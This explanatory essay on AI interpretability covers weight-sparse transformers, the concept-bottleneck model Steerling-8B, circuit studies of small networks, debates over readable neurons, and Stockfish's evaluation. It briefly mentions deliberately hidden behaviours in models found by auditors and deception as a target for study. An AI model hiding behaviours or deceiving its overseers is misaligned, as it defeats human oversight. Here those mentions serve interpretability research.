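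To judge readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could still give the right answer a probability of about 86% with every other unit frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or dense, models with the same loss on Python code. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which is good evidence that the network uses it.

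The quotation-mark circuit has 9 connections, small enough to describe in full. Two units in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it records where the quoted text began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the current position. The network then produces a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

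Another circuit let the researchers predict mistakes they had not yet seen. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the network averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and treats the list as nested if the average is high. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average, and a stray bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both caused the complete sparse network to make mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense networks of similar ability, so studying the circuit may help explain ordinary models too.

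These were among the simplest circuits the team found, and each took a researcher roughly a day of work. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, few of which matter for this task. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one by one, far more than in dense models. The models were again small. The dense model used for comparison, Pythia-70m, has 70 million parameters.

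### Why the zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. If the same ratio held at that size, which nobody has tested, training a sparse model of equal ability would take between 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

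Part of this extra compute is due to the design of today's chips. Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, as large as 128 by 256. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, such a block contains about 33 useful weights, and the other multiplications are all by zero. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits, which can skip the zeros. Doing only 1 in 1,000 of the multiplications, at one sixteenth of the speed, would in theory make the network run about 60 times faster. In practice, fetching scattered numbers from memory would cancel some of that gain.

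A chip designed for sparse networks would help but could not close the gap. Any weight might have to reach any part of such a chip, and the wiring for that takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse networks can never be as efficient per operation as dense ones.

The training method also requires extra computation and memory. A weight that is zero now may become useful later, so the program keeps calculating how every weight should change, including the zeros, and stores records for all of them. Researchers might find a more efficient way to choose which weights to keep, but early attempts at OpenAI to reduce these records made training noticeably worse.

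The rest of the overhead comes from the task itself, and it may be much smaller than the total. For a network of a given overall size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. However, when the team made the network wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller. Sparsity therefore seems to require few extra multiplications by nonzero weights, at least at this scale. Most of the overhead comes from storing, moving and training the zeros.

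This is encouraging for anyone who thinks opacity is avoidable, but there are two complications. First, even the sparse models spread some concepts over several units, especially on harder tasks, and Gao and colleagues suspect that a little of this sharing may be fundamentally useful. Second, the chips people have limit their compute in practice, so a builder choosing between a dense model and a sparse one that needs at least 100 times as much compute will choose the dense one, whatever the reason for the difference.

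### Predicting words through named concepts

A design that needs less compute leaves most of the network unchanged and makes only its last step readable. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each of a list of named concepts is present, then calculates its answer as a weighted sum of those estimates. To classify a film review, for example, it might first score the review on "praises the acting" and "complains about the plot".

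*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), by Sun and colleagues, describes a language model with an added layer in which each unit has to learn one concept that people can name. Earlier models of this kind for text relied on GPT-4 to label the concepts in every example, which is expensive for big datasets. The new method doesn't need GPT-4's labels and can handle more than 500,000 examples. It can also generate text, but the concepts still come from short lists made for particular tasks. For one collection of news articles, according to Madsen and colleagues, the concepts were categories such as world, sport, business and technology.

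Such a list may be enough for a news classifier, but it is far too short for a model that has to write about any topic. The company Guide Labs tried to make the list long enough in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

Guide Labs used other AI models to build the list. One model labeled 44 million short passages with about 500 million descriptive tags, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident". Programs grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts with names and descriptions. A smaller model then marked which concepts appear in each passage of the training text, about 1.5 trillion tokens in all.

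Steerling-8B processes text through 32 ordinary transformer layers. Just before it chooses a word, an added module splits the final internal state into three parts. The first is a sum of patterns for the named concepts. The second is a similar sum for 101,196 further concepts that are learned during training and have no names in advance. The third is the remainder. Each candidate word's score is the sum of the contributions from these parts, so a reader can see how much each one added. For example, a score of 5 for "goal" could consist of 3 from "football", 0.5 from "sports journalism", 1 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder.

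The model also learns by filling in hidden tokens rather than always predicting the next one. Because its training texts contain gaps, people can hide a given word and test how the answer changes. Ordinary language models aren't trained on text with gaps, so the same test may only show how they react to unfamiliar input.

### How much the concepts explain

Guide Labs correctly describes the split into three parts as exact, but the leftover is defined as everything the concepts miss, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were nonsense. The concepts' share of the scores matters more. By Madsen and colleagues' measure, it is about 88% before the model is trained to follow instructions and 89% afterwards. This share includes both named and unnamed concepts, and there are three unnamed concepts for every named one.

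The leftover also matters more than its share suggests. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed it and forced everything through the concepts. Accuracy on a test that asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would get 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The researchers judged this loss too large and kept the leftover. This is probably the most direct evidence in the report that a fully readable last step reduces ability, although the trial was small and a better set of concepts might do less harm.

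The names may also be wrong. Guide Labs showed people lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept. Participants found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and saw no clear idea in 17%. In a blind comparison, they rated the automatic names slightly higher than names other people had written, at an average of 3.98 versus 3.50 out of 5. This is a fair test of the names as labels for text, but it doesn't show what the corresponding numbers inside Steerling-8B represent. For example, Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept called "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender.

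A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raised a related worry that training a model to match labels might make it look readable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The design rules out the extreme case, since the concepts' contributions are part of the sum that determines each word. But the sum explains only the last step. A reader who learns that "algebra" added 2 points to the answer "42" still doesn't know why the answer is 42, because the 32 layers before the module produce that answer, and they are as hard to read as any others. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

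To test whether people can use the concepts to change what the model does, the researchers picked 72 concepts at random and strengthened each one while the model was writing. After some training for this purpose, the model scored 1.15 out of 2 on a measure that combines how clearly the concept appears with how well the text reads. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on an earlier version of the model. An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), tested using Steerling-8B's concepts to fix its mistakes on medical questions, and tested other methods on an ordinary model. It concluded that such methods can't correct a model's errors, even when the model's internal state contains almost all the information needed.

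### What Steerling-8B costs

The concept module itself adds only 3% to 4% to the operations per token in training, based on the formula in Madsen and colleagues. Labelling the training text adds perhaps another 2%, assuming the 0.6-billion-parameter labelling model uses two operations per parameter per token. Unlike weight-sparse networks, the module consists of dense multiplications, so it runs well on today's chips.

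Filling in hidden tokens can take much more computation when the model is running. In Guide Labs' tests of the finished model, it worked on blocks of 64 tokens and filled in one token per pass, which takes roughly 64 times as many operations per token as an ordinary model that stores its earlier work. The model can save time by filling in several tokens per pass. The concept module also works in ordinary models, though without the training on gaps.

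To measure how much ability the design gives up, Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models with and without concepts. They concluded that the concept module reduces ability by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. Their four measures of readability also improved with size, though training directly rewarded three of them. But the loss curves are hard to interpret because the long list of concepts makes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters, which makes small readable models look unusually bad and the improvement with size look unusually steep. Steerling-8B also used about 250 times as much compute as the largest readable models in that series.

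At full size, the only comparison is with other groups' models. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap was much wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks and five of those models averaged 45.4%. LLaDA 8B, which also learns by filling in hidden tokens, scored 54.7%.

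These gaps don't cleanly measure how much capability is lost to transparency, because the other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute and Guide Labs made mistakes unrelated to concepts. It used too little mathematics and code at first, and it hid so many tokens late in training that scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from their peak. Measuring the loss would require a model with the same data and compute as Steerling-8B but no concepts. The current results show that a model with a readable last step can be about as good as Llama 2, a well-known model from 2023, but they don't show that making it readable left its capability unchanged.

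The table puts the designs side by side.

| Design | Size | Price | What became readable | What stayed opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's copy | 16 million features | Loss equal to that of a model with 10% of the training compute | Which features are active at one point in the network | Whatever the copy leaves out, and how the network computes the features |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, for training and running | Complete circuits for a few simple Python tasks | Harder tasks, and most of the network |
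| Concept bottleneck language models | Short lists of concepts | A new list for each task | Which concepts led to a classification | How the network detects the concepts |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | 3% to 4% more operations per token in training, plus labelling; unknown loss of ability | How much each concept added to a word's score | The 32 layers before the last step, the leftover and many unnamed concepts |

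The designs that need little extra compute make only a small part of the model's computation readable, while the one that exposes whole mechanisms needs by far the most. Four designs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the moderate version of the claim, that readable systems are possible but need more compute.

### From small models to frontier ones

None of these readable models is nearly as capable as a frontier system, so any conclusion about frontier systems depends on how the overhead of readability changes with size. For concept modules, Madsen and colleagues expect the share of parameters to fall below 1% in frontier models. That assumes the list of concepts stays the same length, but a more capable model may need more concepts, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions. By their formula, a million named concepts in a model of Steerling-8B's size would add nearly as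 many operations as the rest of the network uses. They could reduce that number by compressing the module, as they already do for the unnamed concepts, though in their trials compression shifted some of the work to the leftover.

Larger weight-sparse networks offer a better trade-off between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger and so harder to read. The researchers consider it infeasible to build a readable frontier model this way and would be content to reach the level of GPT-3.

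Human labour is another limit. At one researcher-day per circuit, a model with a million circuits would take about 4,000 working years to understand, and the harder circuits would surely take longer than a day each. AI systems could do much of this work, and Gao and colleagues expect this to be necessary.

A small readable model might still help people understand a large opaque one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with translators between them at each layer, so that changing a named unit in the sparse network produced a matching change in the dense one. When they switched the sparse network's signal from "double quotation mark" to "single", the dense network became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. With this approach, a company could keep its efficient model and use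 the large amount of compute that sparse training needs only for behaviour it worries about, such as deception.

That would work only if large models do complicated things in roughly the way small models do simple ones. Some evidence supports this. Sparse and dense models do poorly at predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models that started from different random numbers. But deceiving someone may not have the kind of short explanation that closing a quotation has in any system. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

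## What researchers find when they take trained networks apart

Ordinary training rewards a network for low loss but not for being easy to understand. The trained network might carry out a simple procedure that nobody has looked for, or one too complicated for anyone to understand. To find out which, researchers in mechanistic interpretability remove or alter parts of the network, observe how its output changes, and try to work out what procedure the weights carry out.

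### Addition on a clock

The best-known success is described in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12.

The network solves the problem by treating each number as the angle of a clock hand. It combines the two angles using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, then scores each possible answer, giving the highest score to the one where the hand ends up. It uses five hands at different speeds because, with one slow hand, neighbouring answers would be only about 3 degrees apart and would get almost the same score. Adding 1 moves the five hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places. If all five count equally,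 an answer's score is the sum of the cosines of the angles by which the hands miss it. The right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting everything except those five speeds from the final scores, which even lowered the loss. They had trained the network with a penalty on large weights. It first memorised the training examples, and the rotations only gradually replaced the memorised answers.

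Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found, in their 2023 paper *The Clock and the Pizza*, that slightly different networks learn a different method for the same task. These networks place both numbers on a circle and take the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then at the centre. The network therefore needs several circles, so that others can give the answer when one fails. Some networks ran more than one method in parallel.

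Even in the clean case, researchers at first knew what went into the network's middle layer and what came out, but not how its units did the trigonometry. In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues showed that in networks of the midpoint kind, each unit contributes something like one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles. So people can read this network, but it took several research groups more than a year to explain how it does a task that fits in one line of code.

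### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and the result looks much messier. In their 2024 paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied several of these models and found that they rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method or a memorised table. Each of the important units responds to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as a result between 150 and 180 or a particular last digit, and raises the scores of answers that fit.

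For 226 − 68, for example, a unit for results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. A unit for results ending in 8 reduces these to 158, 168 and 178, and one for results between 140 and 165 leaves only 158. No single unit computes the answer, but together they determine it. Switching off the units whose patterns fitted a given problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other units.

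This is close to what the claim about learned shortcuts predicts, since the heuristics are learned and numerous. But a person can understand each one in seconds. Predicting which sums the combined heuristics will get wrong is harder, because that depends on how strongly many units promote each answer.

Later studies found more order than the word "bag" suggests. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a spiral. A number's distance along the spiral gives its rough size, and its angle, measured at several rates of turning, gives features such as the last digit. They argue that the models add by rotating these spirals, much as the small network rotates its clock hands, though they could not determine exactly how. The same year, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One produces a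 sum of about 92 and the other a last digit of 5, which together give 95. The heuristics may therefore reflect a few regular mechanisms that researchers had earlier examined only one unit at a time.

### Finding the second-largest number

Addition has a rich mathematical structure that a network can exploit. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) contains very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on plainer tasks. The Center has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

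These networks read the list one number at a time and store a few running values in hidden neurons. At each step, a neuron's new value is a weighted sum of all the old values and the latest number, or zero if that sum is negative. After the last number, the network scores each position in the list and picks the one with the highest score.

The smallest network has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. Its lists contain only two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one. The Center understands it well enough to build a better version by hand, with weights of 1 and −1. In that version, the first neuron ends with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't, and the second neuron ends with the amount by which the first exceeds the second, or zero. With the list 3, 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the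 second, or 2, and the score for the second position is −2. The network correctly picks the first position, and it picks correctly for every pair of different numbers.

The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights don't balance exactly. It makes a mistake on about one list in 13,000, when the two numbers are almost equal. The Center derived that error rate from the weights with a few operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

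It also tests whether an explanation is complete by counting, in bits, the surprising facts about the weights that the explanation must check. In this case, checking the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four takes 14 bits, and comparing two coefficients in each of four situations takes 4 more. In two further situations the coefficients match to about 1 part in 2,048, which adds 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than training had to get right to produce the network, which would leave nothing surprising unexplained.

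The next network has 4 hidden neurons and 32 parameters, takes lists of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every situation would already make the explanation too long, so the researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to group similar situations. They think they more or less fully understand this network, and they built a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

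They have not managed this with the network that has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, which takes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2<sup>160</sup> combinations. Many of these never occur, but there are far too many to check individually.

The researchers did find some readable parts. Two neurons together track the largest number so far. The first stores the previous record, and the second stores the amount by which the latest number beat it. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 2.0, the first neuron's values are 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.2, and the second's are 0.5, 0.7, 0 and 0.8. Three more neurons compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of those leave one recent number out of the maximum. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then becomes the second-largest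 number.

The Center extended this idea to build a network by hand that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time. But the trained network's other 11 neurons are mostly connected to many others, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their design. Their descriptions of the five readable neurons are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated ones.

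### Whether the small size causes the opacity

The readable network is more accurate than the trained one but also bigger. Its 22 hidden neurons give it room for 726 parameters, compared with 432 for the trained network. This fits the idea that a tight limit on memory makes a network share its neurons between jobs, which makes them hard to read. But it is weak evidence, because nobody has shown that a readable network with 16 neurons could not reach 95.3%, and in the two-number case the readable network is the same size as the trained one and makes no mistakes. Even with 22 neurons, training might still produce a network that is hard to read.

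An ordinary program can do this task with a short loop that reads the list and keeps track of the two largest numbers so far and their positions. The loop is always right and needs at most about 20 comparisons for ten numbers, while the trained network does about 2,900 multiplications. So neither the task nor limited compute made an opaque solution necessary here. The opacity came from training this kind of network, which is evidence against the view that models are hard to read only because the world is complicated.

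But people already knew a short solution to this task. For recognising a face or continuing a story, nobody has a short program to compare with the network, and there may not be one. A single task also can't show how often training misses a simple solution that exists.

Readers of AlgZoo soon made some progress on the 432-parameter network. One found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another replaced all but the two largest numbers in each list with zeros, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its mistakes therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron greatly worsened the network's performance.

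The second reader also found that the neurons' values together move along a spiral as the network reads, and that the angle on the spiral records a number's position. A smaller signal, about a quarter as strong, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Rotation had appeared again, though this task has nothing to do with clocks. But the reader found these patterns by running the network, and the Center's standard requires deriving the network's accuracy from its weights.

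That standard is stricter than most people need. Someone who knows about the running maximum, the spiral and the interference can explain many of the network's answers and predict the kind of list it will get wrong. But the Center argues that language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand language models completely must first be able to understand networks like this one.

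### Proofs that are shorter than a full check

Another way to test an explanation of a network is to see whether it helps prove, with less computation, that the network is accurate. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in their 2024 paper *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them, which gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works.

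A shorter proof has to use the network's structure. These networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. A proof can check that attention rises with size and that copying works, and then put an upper limit on how often the network could be wrong. The researchers wrote 102 such proof strategies. The shorter proofs required more understanding of the network but guaranteed a lower minimum accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful explanation guaranteed a higher minimum.

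The main obstacle was noise in the weights that control attention. These weights contain a clear pattern, which ranks numbers by size, plus small leftovers with no visible pattern. A proof that doesn't examine every leftover must assume that they all shift the result in the wrong direction. If 64 leftovers each add or subtract 1, the proof must allow for a total of 64, although random signs would typically give about 8. These worst-case assumptions accumulate from one step of the network to the next, until the proof guarantees very little.

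The leftover noise probably hides no second mechanism, and a person who ignored it would still have the right idea of what the network does. But someone who needs a guarantee about rare cases can't ignore it. The mechanistic estimates described earlier avoid some of this difficulty, but they give up proof to do so.

### The case for readable neurons

Researchers are far from being able to give such complete accounts of large language models, so they have concentrated on finding parts they can understand. For years most of the field thought that single neurons, the hidden units in the blocks between a transformer's attention layers, were the wrong place to look, despite being the obvious candidates. In a well-known paper, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron in the image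 model InceptionV1, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents this as the standard view.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they rarely interfere with each other. If this is right, opacity follows fairly directly from a limit on the network's size. The idea also led researchers to train sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the concepts.

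In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped find the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them, because the supposedly unrelated triggers often have something in common. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both. Other neurons gain new triggers in small steps. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the two triggers were unrelated.

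His most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he made some ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The smaller ones used coarser categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars where a bigger one had several for different kinds. If this holds up, a network with too few neurons loses detail but stays readable, which is nearly the opposite of what superposition predicts.

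Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and he counts the two directions separately.) About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the 90% figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on what counts as one job and whether weak responses are included.

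Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about a password-cracking tool and about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, so people don't have to learn to interpret each layer separately.

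Their standard is easier to meet than the old one. The "John" neuron meets it while still responding to two unrelated subjects, so a person who saw it fire would not know which one the text was about. But for working out why a model gave an answer, knowing what a neuron contributes is arguably more useful than knowing what makes it fire.

Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. She believes that models pack concepts together in the channel that carries information between layers, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons. Packing them everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, superposition is real, but some parts of the network remain readable.

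### How well the descriptions work

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, quantified these claims using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description such as "mentions of the Titanic" separates most relevant passages from random ones even if it leaves out some of what the neuron does.

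In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values a model had guessed from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection, which would have been very unlikely if their descriptions were badly wrong. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

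Neuron descriptions also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that the results of such tests depend on the text used. Because people mainly want explanations when a model does something unexpected, it proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, on prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, and on new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For example, anyone who reads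 a question about the author of the fourth Gospel can guess that the model will answer "John" without knowing about the "John" neuron.

### Knowing the parts and knowing the whole

*Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Both this figure and the 90% figure can be true, because researchers can know what a neuron does without knowing how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

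A model can use a small number of neurons to answer a narrow question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". In a sentence that begins "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". When the researchers fixed all but the 200 or so most important neurons at their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct form. Without those neurons, the preference almost disappeared. These circuits were as small as those built from an autoencoder's features, but did not require training a second network. The team also found a set of neurons that the model uses to get from a city to its state when asked for the state's capital, and changed the answer by altering them.

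But the experiment measured only the preference for one verb form over another. The averages can preserve the rest of the model's work, such as predicting that a verb should come next at all. Predicting a word from scratch takes far more neurons. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups, the loss rose by 2.9%. If a tenfold cut in training compute raises a model's loss by about 15%, the rate given earlier for ordinary language models, then a 2.9% rise is like losing more than a third of the compute.

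inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needed per token. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
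| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If all 286,000 neurons had perfect descriptions and someone spent a minute on each, a single token would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two working years. That person would still have to work out how the neurons affect one another. The authors also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from how the models sort tokens into groups. They have not yet checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire tested.

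Few questions require reading all those neurons, and AI agents can read much faster than people. A practical investigation would look for the few hundred neurons that matter to a particular decision, as Arora and colleagues did. That works only when the investigator knows which decision to examine, and a safety team looking for unknown faults doesn't know that.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to understand whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. A year later, Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's main reason is that safety work needs such results soon.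 These shifts suggest that even well-funded teams don't expect to fully understand networks in time for that work, though they don't show that full understanding is impossible.

### Whether better models are easier to read

Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, has conjectured that as models improve, they become harder to read, then easier, then harder again. According to Evan Hubinger's 2019 summary of Olah's views, very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat stronger ones use confused concepts because they lack the capacity to express better ones. Models near human ability form crisp concepts that people recognise, and models far beyond it may use concepts that people don't have.

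The AlgZoo networks are consistent with the first fall, since the Center's understanding fails somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters. However, the larger networks also process longer lists, so the task gets harder as the model grows.

The evidence for the rise is mixed. Anthropic's raters could not interpret the median neuron in a one-layer language model in 2023, while Cammarata finds most neurons readable in vastly larger models. But the tools improved greatly in the three years between the two studies, so the results can't be compared directly. His experiments with InceptionV1 fit the conjecture less well. Changes in design made the model far more readable at the same size, while a 300-fold change in size made little difference, so readability may depend more on a network's design than on its capability.

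The counts of neurons per token suggest that as models grow, the whole may become harder to follow even as the parts become clearer, because more parts take part in each prediction. A single curve therefore can't describe how both change with model size.

Nobody has yet properly tested whether the second fall happens. Cammarata reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of parameters, which is some evidence against it, but outsiders can't inspect the strongest models at the leading laboratories. The usual methods might also miss alien concepts, since a researcher or an AI agent describes a neuron in terms that people already use. Some of the 2% to 4% of neurons that Cammarata can't explain could represent such concepts, as could neurons whose descriptions are plausible but slightly wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have barely begun to look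 for concepts that matter to a model and fit no human category.

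## Hand-written against learned methods in chess, weather and common-sense knowledge

Taking a network apart can show how it works, but not whether people could have written something as good by hand. In chess, weather forecasting and common-sense reasoning, people spent decades working on readable, hand-written systems before learned methods took on the same job, so these histories offer some evidence. They aren't controlled experiments, because the learned methods usually also had more data, faster hardware or more researchers.

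### Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, is the strongest in the world. It looks ahead with alpha-beta search and uses an evaluation function to judge the positions where the search stops. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), people wrote that function by hand from the first release in 2008 until version 12 in 2020.

The function added up scores for ideas that chess players already use, such as material, mobility, threats, control of space and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). Each idea had one value for the middle of the game and another for the endgame. Stockfish could print these scores as a table, so a player might learn that White was ahead mainly because Black's pieces had few squares to move to. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one user wrote that many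 grandmasters he knew found it useful to compare this evaluation with the newer, opaque one.

The table explained the score of one position, but Stockfish chooses a move after examining millions of positions. A person can follow the main line of the search, which sometimes explains the choice, for instance by showing that taking a pawn loses the queen, but often doesn't. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) notes that an engine's evaluation shows which move it rates best but not the chess ideas behind the choice. It also tested eight large language models as commentators and found that their explanations often relied on surface-level observations. So even the old Stockfish was only partly readable, although people had written all of it.

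### What the network added

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network as an alternative way to evaluate positions. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* explains how it works. The first layer has about 10.5 million parameters, and its inputs record which piece stands on which square relative to each king. When a knight moves, only two of the inputs for each king change, so the engine subtracts one column of numbers and adds another instead of recalculating the layer. The remaining layers have only 17,500 parameters. Even so, the network cut the engine's speed from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million.

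The version with the network was still much stronger at equal thinking time. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game match in which that version scored about 63% of the points, equivalent to a lead of 93 Elo points. With eight processor threads and twice the time, the lead was 89 Elo points.

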